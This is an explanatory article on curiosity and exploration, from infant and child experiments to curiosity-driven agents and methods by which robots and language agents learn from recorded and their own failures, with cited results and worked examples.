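Infants can also learn from a failed prediction without acting. Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, tested 110 infants aged 11 months. In the first experiment, some infants saw a toy roll down a ramp and behind a screen, towards a solid wall. When the experimenter removed the screen, the toy either rested against the wall or appeared to have passed through it. Other infants saw the experimenter hide a toy, which then turned up either where it had been hidden or behind a different screen.

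All the infants had ten seconds to look at the outcome. The experimenter then moved the toy up and down while a sound played, such as a squeak. To test whether the infants had linked the sound to the toy, the researchers later played the sound while showing that toy beside a new one. Infants who had seen the impossible event looked more at the original toy when they heard its sound. Infants who had seen the ordinary event showed no sign of having learned the link.

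Two further experiments tested other explanations. In one, the researchers played a different sound in the test, and infants didn't look more at the surprising toy, so they weren't simply drawn to it. In the other, infants saw an impossible event, and the experimenter then taught them the sound of an unrelated toy. They didn't learn it, though general excitement should have helped them with either toy.

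In the last experiment, 40 infants had a minute to explore the toy they had watched and a new one. After an ordinary event they showed no preference, but after an impossible one they preferred the toy that had behaved strangely. Infants who had seen it pass through a wall tended to bang it, which tests whether it is solid, while those who had seen it float tended to drop it, which tests whether it needs support. A reward for prediction error would explain why they returned to the toy, but not why they matched their actions to what they had seen, which looks more like choosing the most informative test.

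*Telling Apart Motor Noise and Exploratory Behavior, in Early Development* interprets such behaviour more sceptically. Surprise may simply make infants' actions more varied, as it does in rats, and infants may then repeat whichever actions turn out to be informative, without needing a hypothesis. The evidence that infants match the test to the surprise is weak, because Stahl and Feigenson had only ten infants in each group and their result for dropping fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Psychologists also disagree about why infants look longer at impossible events, and some attribute it to visual features alone, according to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*.

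Infants also seem to explore more after events that are improbable but physically possible. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe an experiment by Sim and Xu in which an experimenter appeared to draw balls at random from two boxes of mixed colours, and every ball from one box was the same colour. Afterwards, 13-month-old infants spent more time touching and reaching into that box.

### Two levers and a duck

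Older children also explore when they can't tell what causes what, even when nothing has surprised them. In *Serious fun*, Schulz and Bonawitz (2007) showed 64 preschoolers (average age 57 months) a red box with two levers. In one condition, the child and the experimenter always pressed their levers together, and a toy duck and a straw puppet always popped up together. In three other conditions, the child also saw each lever pressed alone.

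Suppose one lever raises the duck and the other raises the puppet, but a child doesn't know which does which and considers both possibilities equally likely. Pressing both levers together raises both toys in either case, so it gives the child zero bits of information, however often it is repeated. Pressing one lever alone gives one bit, which is enough to learn what each lever does.

The experimenter then left the child for a minute with the red box and a new yellow one. Children who had never seen the levers work separately played longer with the red box. Two other groups preferred the yellow box, and the last divided its time about equally. If children had been driven by a novelty bonus alone, all four groups would have preferred the yellow box.

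Of the 16 children who had seen only the ambiguous evidence, 12 pressed each lever separately at some point. A child who plays with two levers for a minute may do this by accident, so the difference between the groups is better evidence than this count that ambiguity matters. Schulz and Bonawitz didn't test whether the children worked out which lever did what. They also recruited most of the children at a science museum, where children may be unusually keen to explore.

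### Middling surprise

How much surprise attracts an infant? Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 42 infants aged 7 and 8 months animations of a box that kept opening. Sometimes it contained a toy, and sometimes it was empty. The toy's probability of appearing varied from one box to the next, and each animation ended when the infant looked away for a second. If an outcome had occurred $c$ times in $n$ openings, the researchers measured the surprise of seeing it again as

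$$I=-\log_2\frac{c+1}{n+2}$$

After a toy has appeared four times out of four, the probability that it appears again is 5/6 (0.26 bits), and the probability that the box is empty is 1/6 (2.58 bits). The infants were most likely to look away from very predictable or very surprising events, and least likely to look away at about 1.25 bits, or a probability of about 42%.

The effect was small. In the first experiment, each unit of squared distance from average surprise, on a standardized scale, raised the chance of looking away by 5%. In a second experiment, with 30 infants and three boxes on screen, the increase was 31% or 43%, depending on whether the model accounted for the order of events. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* cites evidence of similar preferences for medium complexity in older children and adults.

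Infants' preference for middling surprise is often compatible with a drive for learning progress, but it isn't the same thing. If a box contains a toy on a random half of its openings, each opening carries about one bit of surprise however long the infant watches, close to the 1.25 bits that held infants' attention best. Learning progress, by contrast, falls to zero once the infant has learned the odds. An agent that simply preferred 1.25 bits would avoid a television full of static, where thousands of random pixels carry far more surprise, but could keep watching coin tosses. Kidd and colleagues didn't test whether the preference helps infants learn.

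### Children who pay more and learn more

If exploring teaches more but earns less reward, children and adults may balance learning and reward differently. Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, compared them in a task with a "learning trap", in which choosing what looks best leads to a false conclusion. For example, suppose berries are red or blue, with spots or stripes, and only the blue spotted ones are bitter. Someone who tastes a blue spotted berry and then avoids all spotted berries will never learn that the red spotted ones are sweet, and so will miss one of the three sweet kinds.

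Preschoolers and school-aged children explored more than adults and learned the true structure of the task better. Exploring also left them worse off, as Gopnik acknowledges in The Wall Street Journal's *Why Children Learn Better Than Adults*. In the third of four studies, Liquin and Gopnik found that children, like adults, predicted this downside but still explored more than adults did. Their choices were therefore exploratory in the strict sense, because they expected other choices to turn out better.

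In the fourth study, children learned like adults when they saw the kind of evidence adults had generated, and adults learned like children when they saw the kind children had generated. At least in this task, children's advantage came from what they tried rather than from learning more from the same evidence.

Exploring more doesn't always lead to higher rewards. The Association for Psychological Science's *Children’s Preference for Learning Could Help Create Curious AI* describes a computer game in which players had 25 clicks to find rewarding tiles, and tiles with similar rewards lay close together. Children tried more different tiles, while adults searched near the good ones and scored higher. With so few clicks, players had little time to use what they discovered. People's goals may also explain part of the difference. In a separate experiment with a choice of machines that gave out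 different amounts, adults explored much like children when the researchers told them to learn as much as they could.

### Why play?

The oldest account of play is that it is practice. A kitten that misses a leaf doesn't go hungry, so it can learn to pounce before its meals depend on it. Practice explains the thousands of steps an infant takes each day, but not why a child would spend a minute on the levers of a box they may never see again. Hypothesis testing could explain the child's interest in the levers, but Schulz and Bonawitz point out that even older children design experiments poorly and tend to change several things at once. A child driven by learning progress needs neither a future use nor a hypothesis, because they just stay with whatever they are getting better at.

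Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz think all such accounts overlook that children at play invent goals of no obvious use and put in more effort than even those goals require. In their experiments, four- and five-year-olds chose needlessly effortful ways to fetch or find things during play, though they acted efficiently when the task was practical. Chu and Schulz suggest that an invented problem helps a child think of new ideas by narrowing the search. For example, a child trying to cross a room without touching the floor must work out which cushions will slide, which the child wouldn't discover by walking across.

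Jin and colleagues' exploration algorithm also sets its own goals, but it chooses them from a complete list of states, whereas a child has to think of goals without such a list.

### A virtual infant and its caregiver

In *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023) put a simulated infant in a room with two balls and a caregiver that followed a script. If the infant turned towards the caregiver or a ball and held out an arm for five time steps, the caregiver started a game. Pointing at the caregiver started hide-and-seek, pointing at the pink ball made the caregiver roll it to the infant, and pointing at the green one made the caregiver throw it around the room. The infant's only reward came from its own curiosity formula.

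The next table compares five curiosity rewards with random action. Results are averaged over three runs of 20 million steps each. The first column shows how evenly the infant covered the room, where 100 is perfectly even. The other columns show the percentage of episodes in which it started each game.

| Reward | Spread around room | Hide-and-seek | Rolling | Throwing | Any game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
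| None (random actions) | 5 | 30 | 9 | 0 | 39 |
| Prediction error | 45 | 7 | 64 | 2 | 73 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 93 | 38 | 35 | 14 | 87 |
| Random network distillation | 87 | 15 | 53 | 23 | 91 |
| Learning progress against an earlier model | 40 | 23 | 14 | 4 | 42 |
| Learning progress against an averaged model | 38 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |

The agents driven by disagreement and random network distillation had the most varied experience. Their world models were also significantly better than those of three of the other agents at predicting what happened to agents with different drives. The exception was the agent that compared its current model with an earlier one, whose world model also did well even though it started games hardly more often than the random agent. Varied behaviour therefore isn't a complete guide to how much an agent has learned.

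The agent with a prediction-error reward spent most of its time in the rolling game batting the ball back and forth between its arms. Its world model never learned to predict this well, even with all the data the agent collected. The ball's motion was too hard for this network to predict, though it wasn't random like a noisy TV. The infants in Kidd and colleagues' experiments looked away from events that were too surprising, so plain prediction error seems a poor model of their curiosity. The poor results for learning progress are harder to interpret, because a formula can fail by estimating progress badly even if children do follow something like learning progress.

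In a second experiment, Doyle and colleagues varied how often the caregiver responded, from 1% to 99% of episodes. Infants with an attentive caregiver built world models that better predicted difficult situations involving people and objects, which suggests that what a young agent can learn by exploring depends partly on how its caregiver responds.

### Children, adults and agents in one game

Doyle and colleagues compared artificial infants only with one another. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared children, adults and trained agents in Crafter, the game behind Craftax. People played for up to 20 minutes; they were not told the goal and saw no score. The agents trained for a million steps with a reward based on entropy, one inspired by information gain, or one for the game's achievements. Adults explored better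 than the entropy and information-gain agents on every measure, and better than children on all but one. The agent rewarded for achievements matched adults in average achievements per episode.

The researchers then calculated how much entropy, information gain and empowerment each player had accumulated. Entropy measured the variety of states a player had visited. Empowerment measures how far a player's actions determine what happens next:

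$$E(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(a;s'\mid s)$$

Empowerment is two bits if four actions lead with certainty to four different results. It is zero if the next state is random whatever the player does, as with a noisy TV.

Only entropy and empowerment were consistently higher in people who got further in the game. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that an explorer should look for variety early and control later.

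These correlations don't show what the players were trying to achieve. The researchers define a state to include the player's inventory, so making new tools leads to new states, and progress in the game automatically tends to raise entropy. Their measure of information gain is also crude. It counts how often a player has tried each action in each state and assigns $\log 2$, or about 0.69, to a first attempt, whether or not anything happens. A player can therefore score highly by trying to craft a pickaxe in front of every kind of object. People may still seek information in Sekar and colleagues' sense, where a result matters only if it improves the world model.

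The comparison with Keller and colleagues' results requires similar caution. Many of their competency drives, which are related to empowerment, did not help in Craftax. Human players already know from years of experience that axes cut trees, so they have less to find out and can pursue control early.

Lidayan and colleagues also recorded what people said to themselves. Children spoke about twice as many words a minute as adults, and they stated a goal in 21% of their remarks, compared with 10% for adults. Children who more often stated goals explored better, but this analysis covered only ten children. This finding gives some support to Chu and Schulz's emphasis on goals, though remarks such as "I need meat!" concern goals that the game suggests, so they provide little evidence about goals children invent.

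### Brains that nobody can copy

One reason to doubt that play holds any lesson for machines is that play and curiosity may be ways to cope with a biological limit machines don't share. A cat can't pass its trained brain to a kitten, and its genes can't hold everything it has learned, so each kitten has to start almost from scratch. Engineers who have trained one robot cat can load its network into every later one, and they can pool the experience of a whole fleet.

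A toddler who falls 102 times a day falls about 18,000 times in six months, and a thousand toddlers fall about 18 million times in total. If a robot also needed 18,000 falls to learn to walk, a thousand robots that shared a network could each learn after about 18 falls.

A fleet of robots may not need curious individuals to explore. In a method called posterior sampling, each robot picks one plausible guess about the world and does what looks best if that guess is true. In the earlier example of two doors, where door B had a 30% chance of being good, about 30 robots in a fleet of 100 would assume it was good and go in. After the first report, all 100 would have the answer.

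A single agent doesn't need to value knowledge for its own sake either, since the possible reward behind door B can be reason enough to try it. But to work that out, the agent has to know how likely the reward is and how large it could be. An agent that has never found a key in Montezuma's Revenge knows neither, so it may still need a curiosity bonus.

Copying also preserves gaps. If the first courier never entered the side passage, a thousand copies of it will lack information about the passage too. A network copied into a different body may have to relearn what it can do, like a crawling infant who has just stood up. Engineers can prepare for this by training one network on many simulated bodies, so that it adapts to a new one within seconds. The falls then happen in simulation, so the simulator has to model them roughly correctly.

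The objection therefore shows that not every agent needs to repeat the same failures, but someone still has to gather the first experience. People have already done this for many everyday situations, and video of their accidents could help agents avoid some of their own. But there are no recordings of anyone using a new machine or building until an agent tries it.

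## Learning from recorded failures: Atari agents and robots

Robots on a shared network can share experience, so many robots could learn from one robot's fall. Engineers often train an agent entirely on offline data, which is recorded experience that the agent learns from without acting. This data may contain many failures, but the agent made none of them. If a failure is useful only for the information it contains, it should be just as useful to an agent that didn't make it.

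### Learning from the passenger seat

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein attached pairs of kittens to a kind of carousel. One kitten in each pair walked, and its movements carried the other in a small gondola, so both saw much the same things. Only the kittens that walked learned to guide their movements by sight, for example by stretching out their paws as they approached a surface.

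The passengers couldn't choose where to go. They also couldn't learn what their own steps do, because those steps had no effect on what they saw. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed the second limitation in an Atari version of the experiment. They trained two networks of the same design, using a refinement of DQN. The active network chose every action in 200 million steps of play. The passive network trained on the same recorded transitions in the same order, including the actions and rewards. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and in which one chose the actions.

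Across 57 games, the passive network generally failed to learn to play well from data that was enough for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two networks rated different actions highest in more than 75% of the recorded states on average. In about 12 games, the passive network greatly overestimated the value of some actions, and the error grew during training.

In a stricter test, Ostrovski and colleagues trained one network normally and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on that play. Although the copy started out exactly as good as the original and trained on the kind of play it would have produced itself, it quickly got worse in all but the easiest games.

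### How an overestimate survives

Suppose the courier robot from the earlier examples has a thousand recorded trips past a junction. On every trip, the driver takes the corridor and earns a reward of 8. The ramp is worth 2, but the network's initial estimate for it is 10. Each time the network trains on a result, its estimate for that action moves halfway to the result. The estimate for the corridor soon settles at 8, while the estimate for the ramp stays at 10 because no recorded trip includes the ramp. When the robot drives itself, it takes the ramp because the estimate is higher, and earns only 2.

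A robot that learns while driving would also take the ramp on its first trip. That failure would lower its estimate for the ramp from 10 to 6, so it would take the corridor on the next trip. A recording of someone else taking the ramp would have corrected the mistake too, but there was none.

The error can also spread. DQN and its relatives train each estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best-looking next action:

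$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and no reward on the way, the step that leads to the junction gets a value of 9 instead of 7.2, even though the recordings cover that step thoroughly.

Researchers had often blamed this spreading for the trouble with offline data. To test this, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network towards targets computed by the active one. It no longer overestimated values compared with the active network, but the gap in performance shrank only a little. They also trained a copied network to predict the total reward that followed each recorded move. Its predictions for those moves became accurate, but its play still collapsed. Training more often on the same data made the passive network worse.

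The passive network came closer to matching the active one when the active network chose more actions at random, because the recordings then included more of the actions it would normally avoid. Randomness in the game itself made little difference, presumably because it adds no new actions to the recordings. The passive network also closed most of the gap when it copied the active network's estimates for every possible action, including actions that were never taken. In the example, this is like being told what the ramp is worth.

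Training a neural network on the corridor also changes its estimate for the ramp, so its values for rarely recorded actions can become inaccurate too. The gap between the active and passive networks narrowed as they shared more layers. A passive network that took all but its last layer from the active one played equally well.

Ostrovski and colleagues also let the passive network play some games and added these to its training data. The gap shrank greatly when the network's own games made up 10% to 20% of the data, and it closed when they made up half. An agent tends to choose actions whose value it overestimates, so its own failures help correct those estimates. Other agents' failures can do the same only if they include those actions. However, the mixed data was also more varied, because it came from two players instead of one. Mixing in a third network's games instead of the passive network's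 own would show how much of the benefit came from variety alone.

### When flawed recordings beat perfect ones

If an agent can't act while it learns, designers can at least make it cautious about actions with little data. Suppose they subtract $6/\sqrt{n}$ from each action's estimated value, where $n$ is the number of recordings of that action, and count an untried action as $n=1$. The corridor, with a thousand recordings, drops from 8 to about 7.8, and the ramp drops from 10 to 4, so the robot now takes the corridor. This caution protects the robot from actions that turn out worse than estimated, but it would also make the robot avoid the ramp if the ramp really were worth 10.

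Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) compared this kind of learner with imitation in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* Let $d^*(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time the best policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the data with that state and action. Then $C^*$ is the largest value of $d^*(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$ over all states and actions. This is Ross and Bagnell's mismatch for a single policy, and it equals 1 when the data come from the best policy itself.

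For $N$ recorded transitions, $|\mathcal S|$ states, an effective horizon $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ and a total reward of at most 1 per trip, the bounds on how far each learner falls short of the best policy are, leaving out constants and logarithms,

$$\text{imitation: } (C^*-1)H+\frac{|\mathcal S|H}{N}\qquad\text{cautious RL: } \sqrt{\frac{C^*|\mathcal S|H}{N}}+\frac{C^*|\mathcal S|H}{N}$$

More data shrinks every term except the first term for imitation, which reflects the flaws an imitator copies. That term is zero when the recordings are perfect, and Kumar and colleagues prove that in this case no offline method can do better than imitation in the worst case.

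They also prove that flawed recordings can be more useful than perfect ones. If the noisy data cover the best policy's states and actions well enough, the bound for cautious reinforcement learning grows with $\sqrt H$. The bound for an imitator with the same amount of expert data grows with $H$. Making a task four times as long doubles the first bound and quadruples the second. An imitator that drifts off the expert's route has no data about where it ends up, while noisy recordings include such detours, how they end and which actions lead back.

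To test this, Kumar and colleagues used a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer and grasp the object inside, sometimes after clearing an obstacle. They recorded 5,000 attempts per task with a script that performed the task well, and kept only successes. They recorded another 5,000 with a noisy version of the script, which opened or closed the drawer only 40% to 50% of the time. The table shows how often the trained policies succeeded.

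| Task | Imitation, expert data | Offline RL, expert data | Offline RL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer is free | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Another open drawer is in the way | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| An object is in the way | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Replacing imitation with reinforcement learning on the same expert data raised success by 9 to 32 percentage points. Replacing the expert data with noisy data raised it by another 41 to 62 points, so most of the improvement came from the data. The noisy data mixed successes with failures that began close to a good route, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent would have learned from failures alone.

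Offline reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning. On expert data, it beat imitation in only one of 11 comparisons without tuning and in eight with tuning. On recordings of people controlling a simulated hand, it had no consistent advantage even with tuning.

On expert data, learning from rewards should have the largest advantage over imitation in tasks with few critical states, which are states where only one or two actions work. A robot can cross a wide hall in many directions and still arrive, but it must steer exactly through a narrow doorway. A learner that sees rewards can quickly settle on any good direction in the hall, while an imitator tries to reproduce the expert's choices everywhere.

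In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) collected data without an expert by letting an agent explore with no reward. They then labelled the recorded experience with the reward for a particular task and trained a policy on it. On this data, ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms matched or beat leading algorithms designed for offline use.

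This qualifies a conjecture by Ostrovski and colleagues that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data. Broad exploration leaves fewer actions whose values a network can overestimate. Researchers can also relabel the same recordings for another task if they can work out that task's reward from them.

### Turning a miss into a hit

If every recorded attempt at a task fails and earns the same reward, a learner can't tell which actions came closer to succeeding. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) proposed a solution in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. Suppose a robot arm has to move its gripper 40 centimetres to the right. Each step earns a reward of 0 if it ends at the target and −1 if it doesn't. The gripper moves right 10 centimetres three times and stops at 30. It gets −1 for each step, the same as if it had moved left.

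Hindsight relabelling stores this attempt a second time, with 30 centimetres as the target. The rewards are now −1, −1 and 0. In general, if $g$ is the original goal and $g'$ is what the agent actually achieved, the method adds

$$\bigl(s,a,s',g',r(s',g')\bigr)\quad\text{to}\quad\bigl(s,a,s',g,r(s',g)\bigr)$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the return from the first step towards the new target is $-1-0.9=-1.9$, compared with $-10$ for an arm that never reaches it. The network takes the target as an input, so what it learns about reaching 30 centimetres also helps it reach 40.

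The method works only if the designers can compute the reward for the substituted goal. It can also credit an action for a lucky result. If a ball reaches some spot after an unlikely bounce, relabelling makes the throw look like a good way to get it there. If a robot arm drops a cup, relabelling counts the drop as a success at putting the cup on the floor. The arm learns how to bring about that outcome, which improves its value function for that goal, but it doesn't learn whether anyone wants the cup there.

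McCallum, Parekh and Suglia (2025), in *FOSSIL*, kept the original goal and gave the agents feedback on their steps instead. The agents followed written instructions, such as to pick up a particular object, in a grid world. A planner produced the training routes. In about two-thirds of the routes in one training set, the researchers replaced some of the planner's moves with random ones. The planner then corrected for these moves, so the routes were suboptimal but still successful.

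When the agents had to find objects with new combinations of colour and shape, plain imitation succeeded in 16.9% of tests after training on good routes and 15.1% after training on the mixed set. Policies that also received feedback did much better with the mixed set, succeeding in 69.6% of tests with numerical rewards and 68.0% with written comments on what the agent had done right or wrong.

The mistakes don't fully explain this. The policies trained with written comments also received them during the test, and their performance collapsed when the comments were missing. McCallum and colleagues compared these policies with ones that had neither mistakes nor feedback, so the effect of feedback on good routes alone is unknown. Flawed routes can sometimes help even a plain imitator. On instructions that combined steps in new ways, adding them raised its success rate from 10.0% to 44.4%, perhaps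 because they provided several examples of how to carry out the same instruction.

### Eight thousand failed pushes

A world model can learn from failures without substituted goals or feedback, both for robots and for language agents that learn from the results of their own actions. In *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared this use of failures with imitation. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to push a T-shaped block into a marked position.

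Zhang and colleagues' world model starts from image features, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained vision network computes from a picture. An encoder compresses the change in these features between two moments into a short code called the residual latent action. The world model predicts this code from the current image and the planned actions, then uses it to predict the later features. Zhang and colleagues first trained a policy by imitation, then trained it further inside the world model, rewarding it more the closer the predicted features stayed to those of a recorded demonstration.

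The researchers then added 8,000 recordings in which noisy pushes left the block in the wrong place. The success rate of imitation fell from 15.1% to 13.6%, while that of the best policy trained inside the world model rose from 20.5% to 22.5%.

The average gain was smaller and lay within the spread between training runs. Mean success rose from 17.3% to 18.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points before and 2.3 after. The best policy's figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers selected it using the same 750 test episodes they used to report its success. The harm to imitation is uncertain too, since it amounts to about 11 fewer successes in 750 episodes.

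The failures had a clearer effect on the world model. Zhang and colleagues took successful sequences of pushes, added a drifting error to the actions, and ran them in both the simulator and the world model. Without the error, the world model reproduced 90% of the successes. With a small error, only 24.0% of the sequences still succeeded in the simulator, but the world model predicted success for 84.8%. Training on additional noisy recordings narrowed this gap at every level of error. When the error was 20 times larger, the gap shrank from 22.6 to 8.9 percentage points. However, this test resembles the added training data, since both contain noisy actions.

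### Why simulators imagine success

*WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gripper that closes slightly to one side of an object and then lifts. The movements look almost the same as in a successful grasp. If the object rises after such movements in nearly every recording, a world model will predict that it rises this time too. As with the ramp, nothing in the data corrects the overestimate.

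A policy that practises inside such a model can learn to do worse. Suppose a careful grasp takes five steps and works 90% of the time, while a hasty one takes three steps and works 20% of the time. The model predicts a 95% chance of success for both. With a reward of 1 on the last step and $\gamma=0.9$, the expected returns are:

| Grasp | In reality | In the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | $0.90\times0.9^4\approx0.59$ | $0.95\times0.9^4\approx0.62$ |
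| Hasty | $0.20\times0.9^2\approx0.16$ | $0.95\times0.9^2\approx0.77$ |

Training inside the model therefore favours the hasty grasp. The model's recordings mostly show the careful grasp, which it predicts almost correctly, so a test on ordinary demonstrations would hardly reveal the problem.

One remedy is to keep the policy close to the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues limited how far practice could shift each action from the one the imitation policy would have chosen. On 50 test episodes, tight limits raised success from 18.0% to between 22% and 23%, while a looser one lowered it to 14.0%. But removing the limit also gave 22.7%, so staying close to the demonstrations doesn't fully explain the improvement. Staying close also prevents the policy from finding behavior very different from the demonstrator's.

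### Matching failures with successes

Liu and colleagues instead added failures to the world model's training data. Some came from simulations with noisy controls, misplaced objects or scripted errors. Others came from half-trained versions of the policy, which tend to fail in subtler ways, such as letting go too early.

A model can train on a missed grasp and still represent it almost the same way as a successful one, because the two differ in only a small part of the image. The researchers therefore matched segments of successful attempts with the most similar-looking failures at the same task, taken from around the moment when things went wrong. If $d$ is a weighted distance between the two futures the model predicts, the training penalty is

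$$\max(0,\;0.7-d)$$

A pair at a distance of 0.2 gets a penalty of 0.5, and a pair at 0.7 or more gets none. This pushes apart the predictions for near-identical successes and failures. The trained model is then used to compute a reward for the robot's policy. The reward is higher when the predicted result of an action is closer to a successful demonstration. The robot doesn't need the world model once the policy is trained.

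Liu and colleagues measured what each step added on three sets of simulated tasks. One set, RoboTwin, has a version with randomized scenes, and another, SimplerEnv, uses two robots.

| Training | RoboTwin | RoboTwin, randomized | LIBERO | SimplerEnv, Google robot | SimplerEnv, WidowX robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 80.1% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| World model, successes only | 82.4% | 81.9% | 97.5% | 69.6% | 63.0% |
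| With failures | 83.0% | 83.5% | 97.8% | 70.7% | 63.4% |
| With failures and matched pairs | 85.7% | 86.1% | 98.4% | 72.0% | 64.8% |

Adding failures raised the success rate by only 0.8 points on average, and pairing them with successes raised it by another 1.7. The model with matched pairs also trained for longer, which may explain some of its lead. Still, the results suggest that a failure is more useful when paired with a success that is nearly identical except for the outcome.

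The choice of reward also mattered. Liu and colleagues measured how well different rewards distinguished successes from failures, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rewards based on similarity to the goal or on plain prediction error scored between 0.47 and 0.50, even with a world model that had trained on failures. The reward based on their weighted distance scored 0.85.

The real-robot experiment used 300 demonstrations and 60 failures for three tasks that required precise placement. The new policy succeeded in 11 of 60 trials (18.3%), compared with 7 of 60 (11.7%) for each of two existing policies. All three policies still tended to repeat an unsuccessful movement after an error.

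### A robot's own failures

Failures that researchers stage in advance may differ from those a particular policy makes. In *WMPO*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) therefore collected failures from the policy they wanted to improve, a vision-language-action model they had trained by imitation. Such a model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

Their world model generates video. It had first trained on a large collection of robot recordings, most of them successful, and couldn't simulate failures faithfully. Training then proceeds in four steps:

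1. The policy makes a set number of attempts at the task, and the researchers record them all.
2. The world model trains on these recordings, which include the policy's typical failures.
3. A second network learns from the same recordings to judge whether a video shows a success.
4. The policy practises inside the world model and makes several attempts from the same starting images.

If attempt $i$ gets a score $R_i$ of 1 for success or 0 for failure, its actions become more or less probable according to

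$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success gets a score of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight have the same outcome, the method discards them because they give no reason to prefer one over another. The policy would therefore learn nothing from a simulator that always predicted success.

On four simulated tasks, the original policy succeeded 33.6% of the time. Practice in the world model raised this to 47.1% with 128 recorded attempts per task and to 57.6% with 1,280. Zhu and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization, which pairs successes with failures and trains the policy to make the successful actions more probable than the failed ones. With the same numbers of attempts, this method raised the success rate to 37.3% and 42.4%.

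The failures thus seem to have helped more as evidence about the environment than as examples of what to avoid. But the world model had already been trained on other robots' recordings, which the other method didn't use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the failures.

The new policy also learned to recover from errors. In one task, the robot had to fit a square piece over a stick. If the piece hit the stick off-centre, the original policy kept pushing until time ran out, because the demonstrations included no collisions. After practice in the world model, the policy lifted the piece, realigned it and tried again, although nobody had demonstrated this.

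As a policy improves, it fails in different situations, so old recordings may become less useful. On a stacking task, Zhu and colleagues repeatedly collected 128 new attempts from the latest policy and trained again. Success kept rising over these rounds, while preference optimization didn't improve steadily.

They also tried the method on a real robot, with the square piece and a clearance of 5 millimetres. They trained the original policy on 200 human demonstrations, and it then made 128 attempts. If it failed as often in these as in the later test, about 60 were failures. Over 30 test trials, the original policy succeeded in 53%, preference optimization in 60% and practice in the world model in 70%. Practice in the world model produced five more successes than the original policy, which is too few to rule out chance.

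## Language agents that try what the expert did not do

A language agent is a language model that acts by writing text, such as a search query, a command or the name of a button, and reads the result as text. Developers mostly train such agents to copy recorded experts. Reinforcement learning is harder to use because many websites give no reward. For example, a website may appear to accept a form without showing whether every field was right. But a website responds to each action, including the wrong ones, and an agent can learn from the response. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed two ways for agents to do this in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*.

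### Clicks that the shopper didn't make

Both methods start from expert demonstrations. At each state $s_i$, where the expert took action $a_i$, the agent tries $K$ other actions and records the state $s_i^j$ that follows each alternative $a_i^j$. The model proposes some of the alternatives, and others are chosen at random from the available actions.

One task in WebShop, a simulated online shop, is to buy blue wireless Bluetooth headphones for less than 130 dollars. A person searches the shop, opens a page for children's headphones at 24.99 dollars, and clicks the colour option "non-ears blue". From the same page, the agent tries the back button, which leads to the search results, and "Buy Now", which leads to a page thanking the customer for the order.

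The first method trains the model to predict these outcomes. Its input is the state and the action, and its target is a short summary of the next page. The loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{predict}}=-\sum_{i,j}\log p_\theta(s_i^j\mid s_i,a_i^j)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the summary. The same network then trains on the expert's actions in the usual way. It ends up with a world model inside its policy instead of a separate simulator, and the total number of training updates is the same as for ordinary imitation.

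The second method is reflection. The model sees the expert's action, the alternatives and all their outcomes, and writes an explanation $c_i^j$ of why the expert's action was better. It then trains to produce the explanation and the expert's action from the state alone:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{reflect}}=-\sum_{i,j}\log p_\theta(c_i^j,a_i\mid s_i)$$

For the headphones, the model's output stated that "non-ears blue" meets the colour requirement. It ruled out the other clicks because they choose another colour, leave the page without choosing, or pick blue headphones with ears, which may not be the style the customer wants, although the customer never mentioned ears. The prompt identifies the expert's action and includes an instruction to justify it, so the model has to produce a justification even if another choice was just as good.

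### Eight benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues trained three models on eight benchmarks. These are the success rates of the smallest, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Task | Imitation | Prediction | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores described in text | 78.1% | 83.6% | 85.9% |
| ScienceWorld | Simple science experiments in text | 51.6% | 55.5% | 56.2% |
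| TravelPlanner | Planning trips within a budget | 19.4% | 28.3% | 32.2% |
| BFCLv3 | Calling software functions | 21.3% | 25.3% | 29.3% |
| Tau-Bench | Customer service for a shop | 24.3% | 26.1% | 28.7% |
| SearchQA (score for overlap with the right answer) | Answering questions by searching | 38.0 | 39.0 | 38.6 |
| WebShop | Online shopping | 41.8% | 60.2% | 52.7% |
| WebArena-Lite | Tasks on realistic websites | 6.1% | 8.5% | 7.3% |

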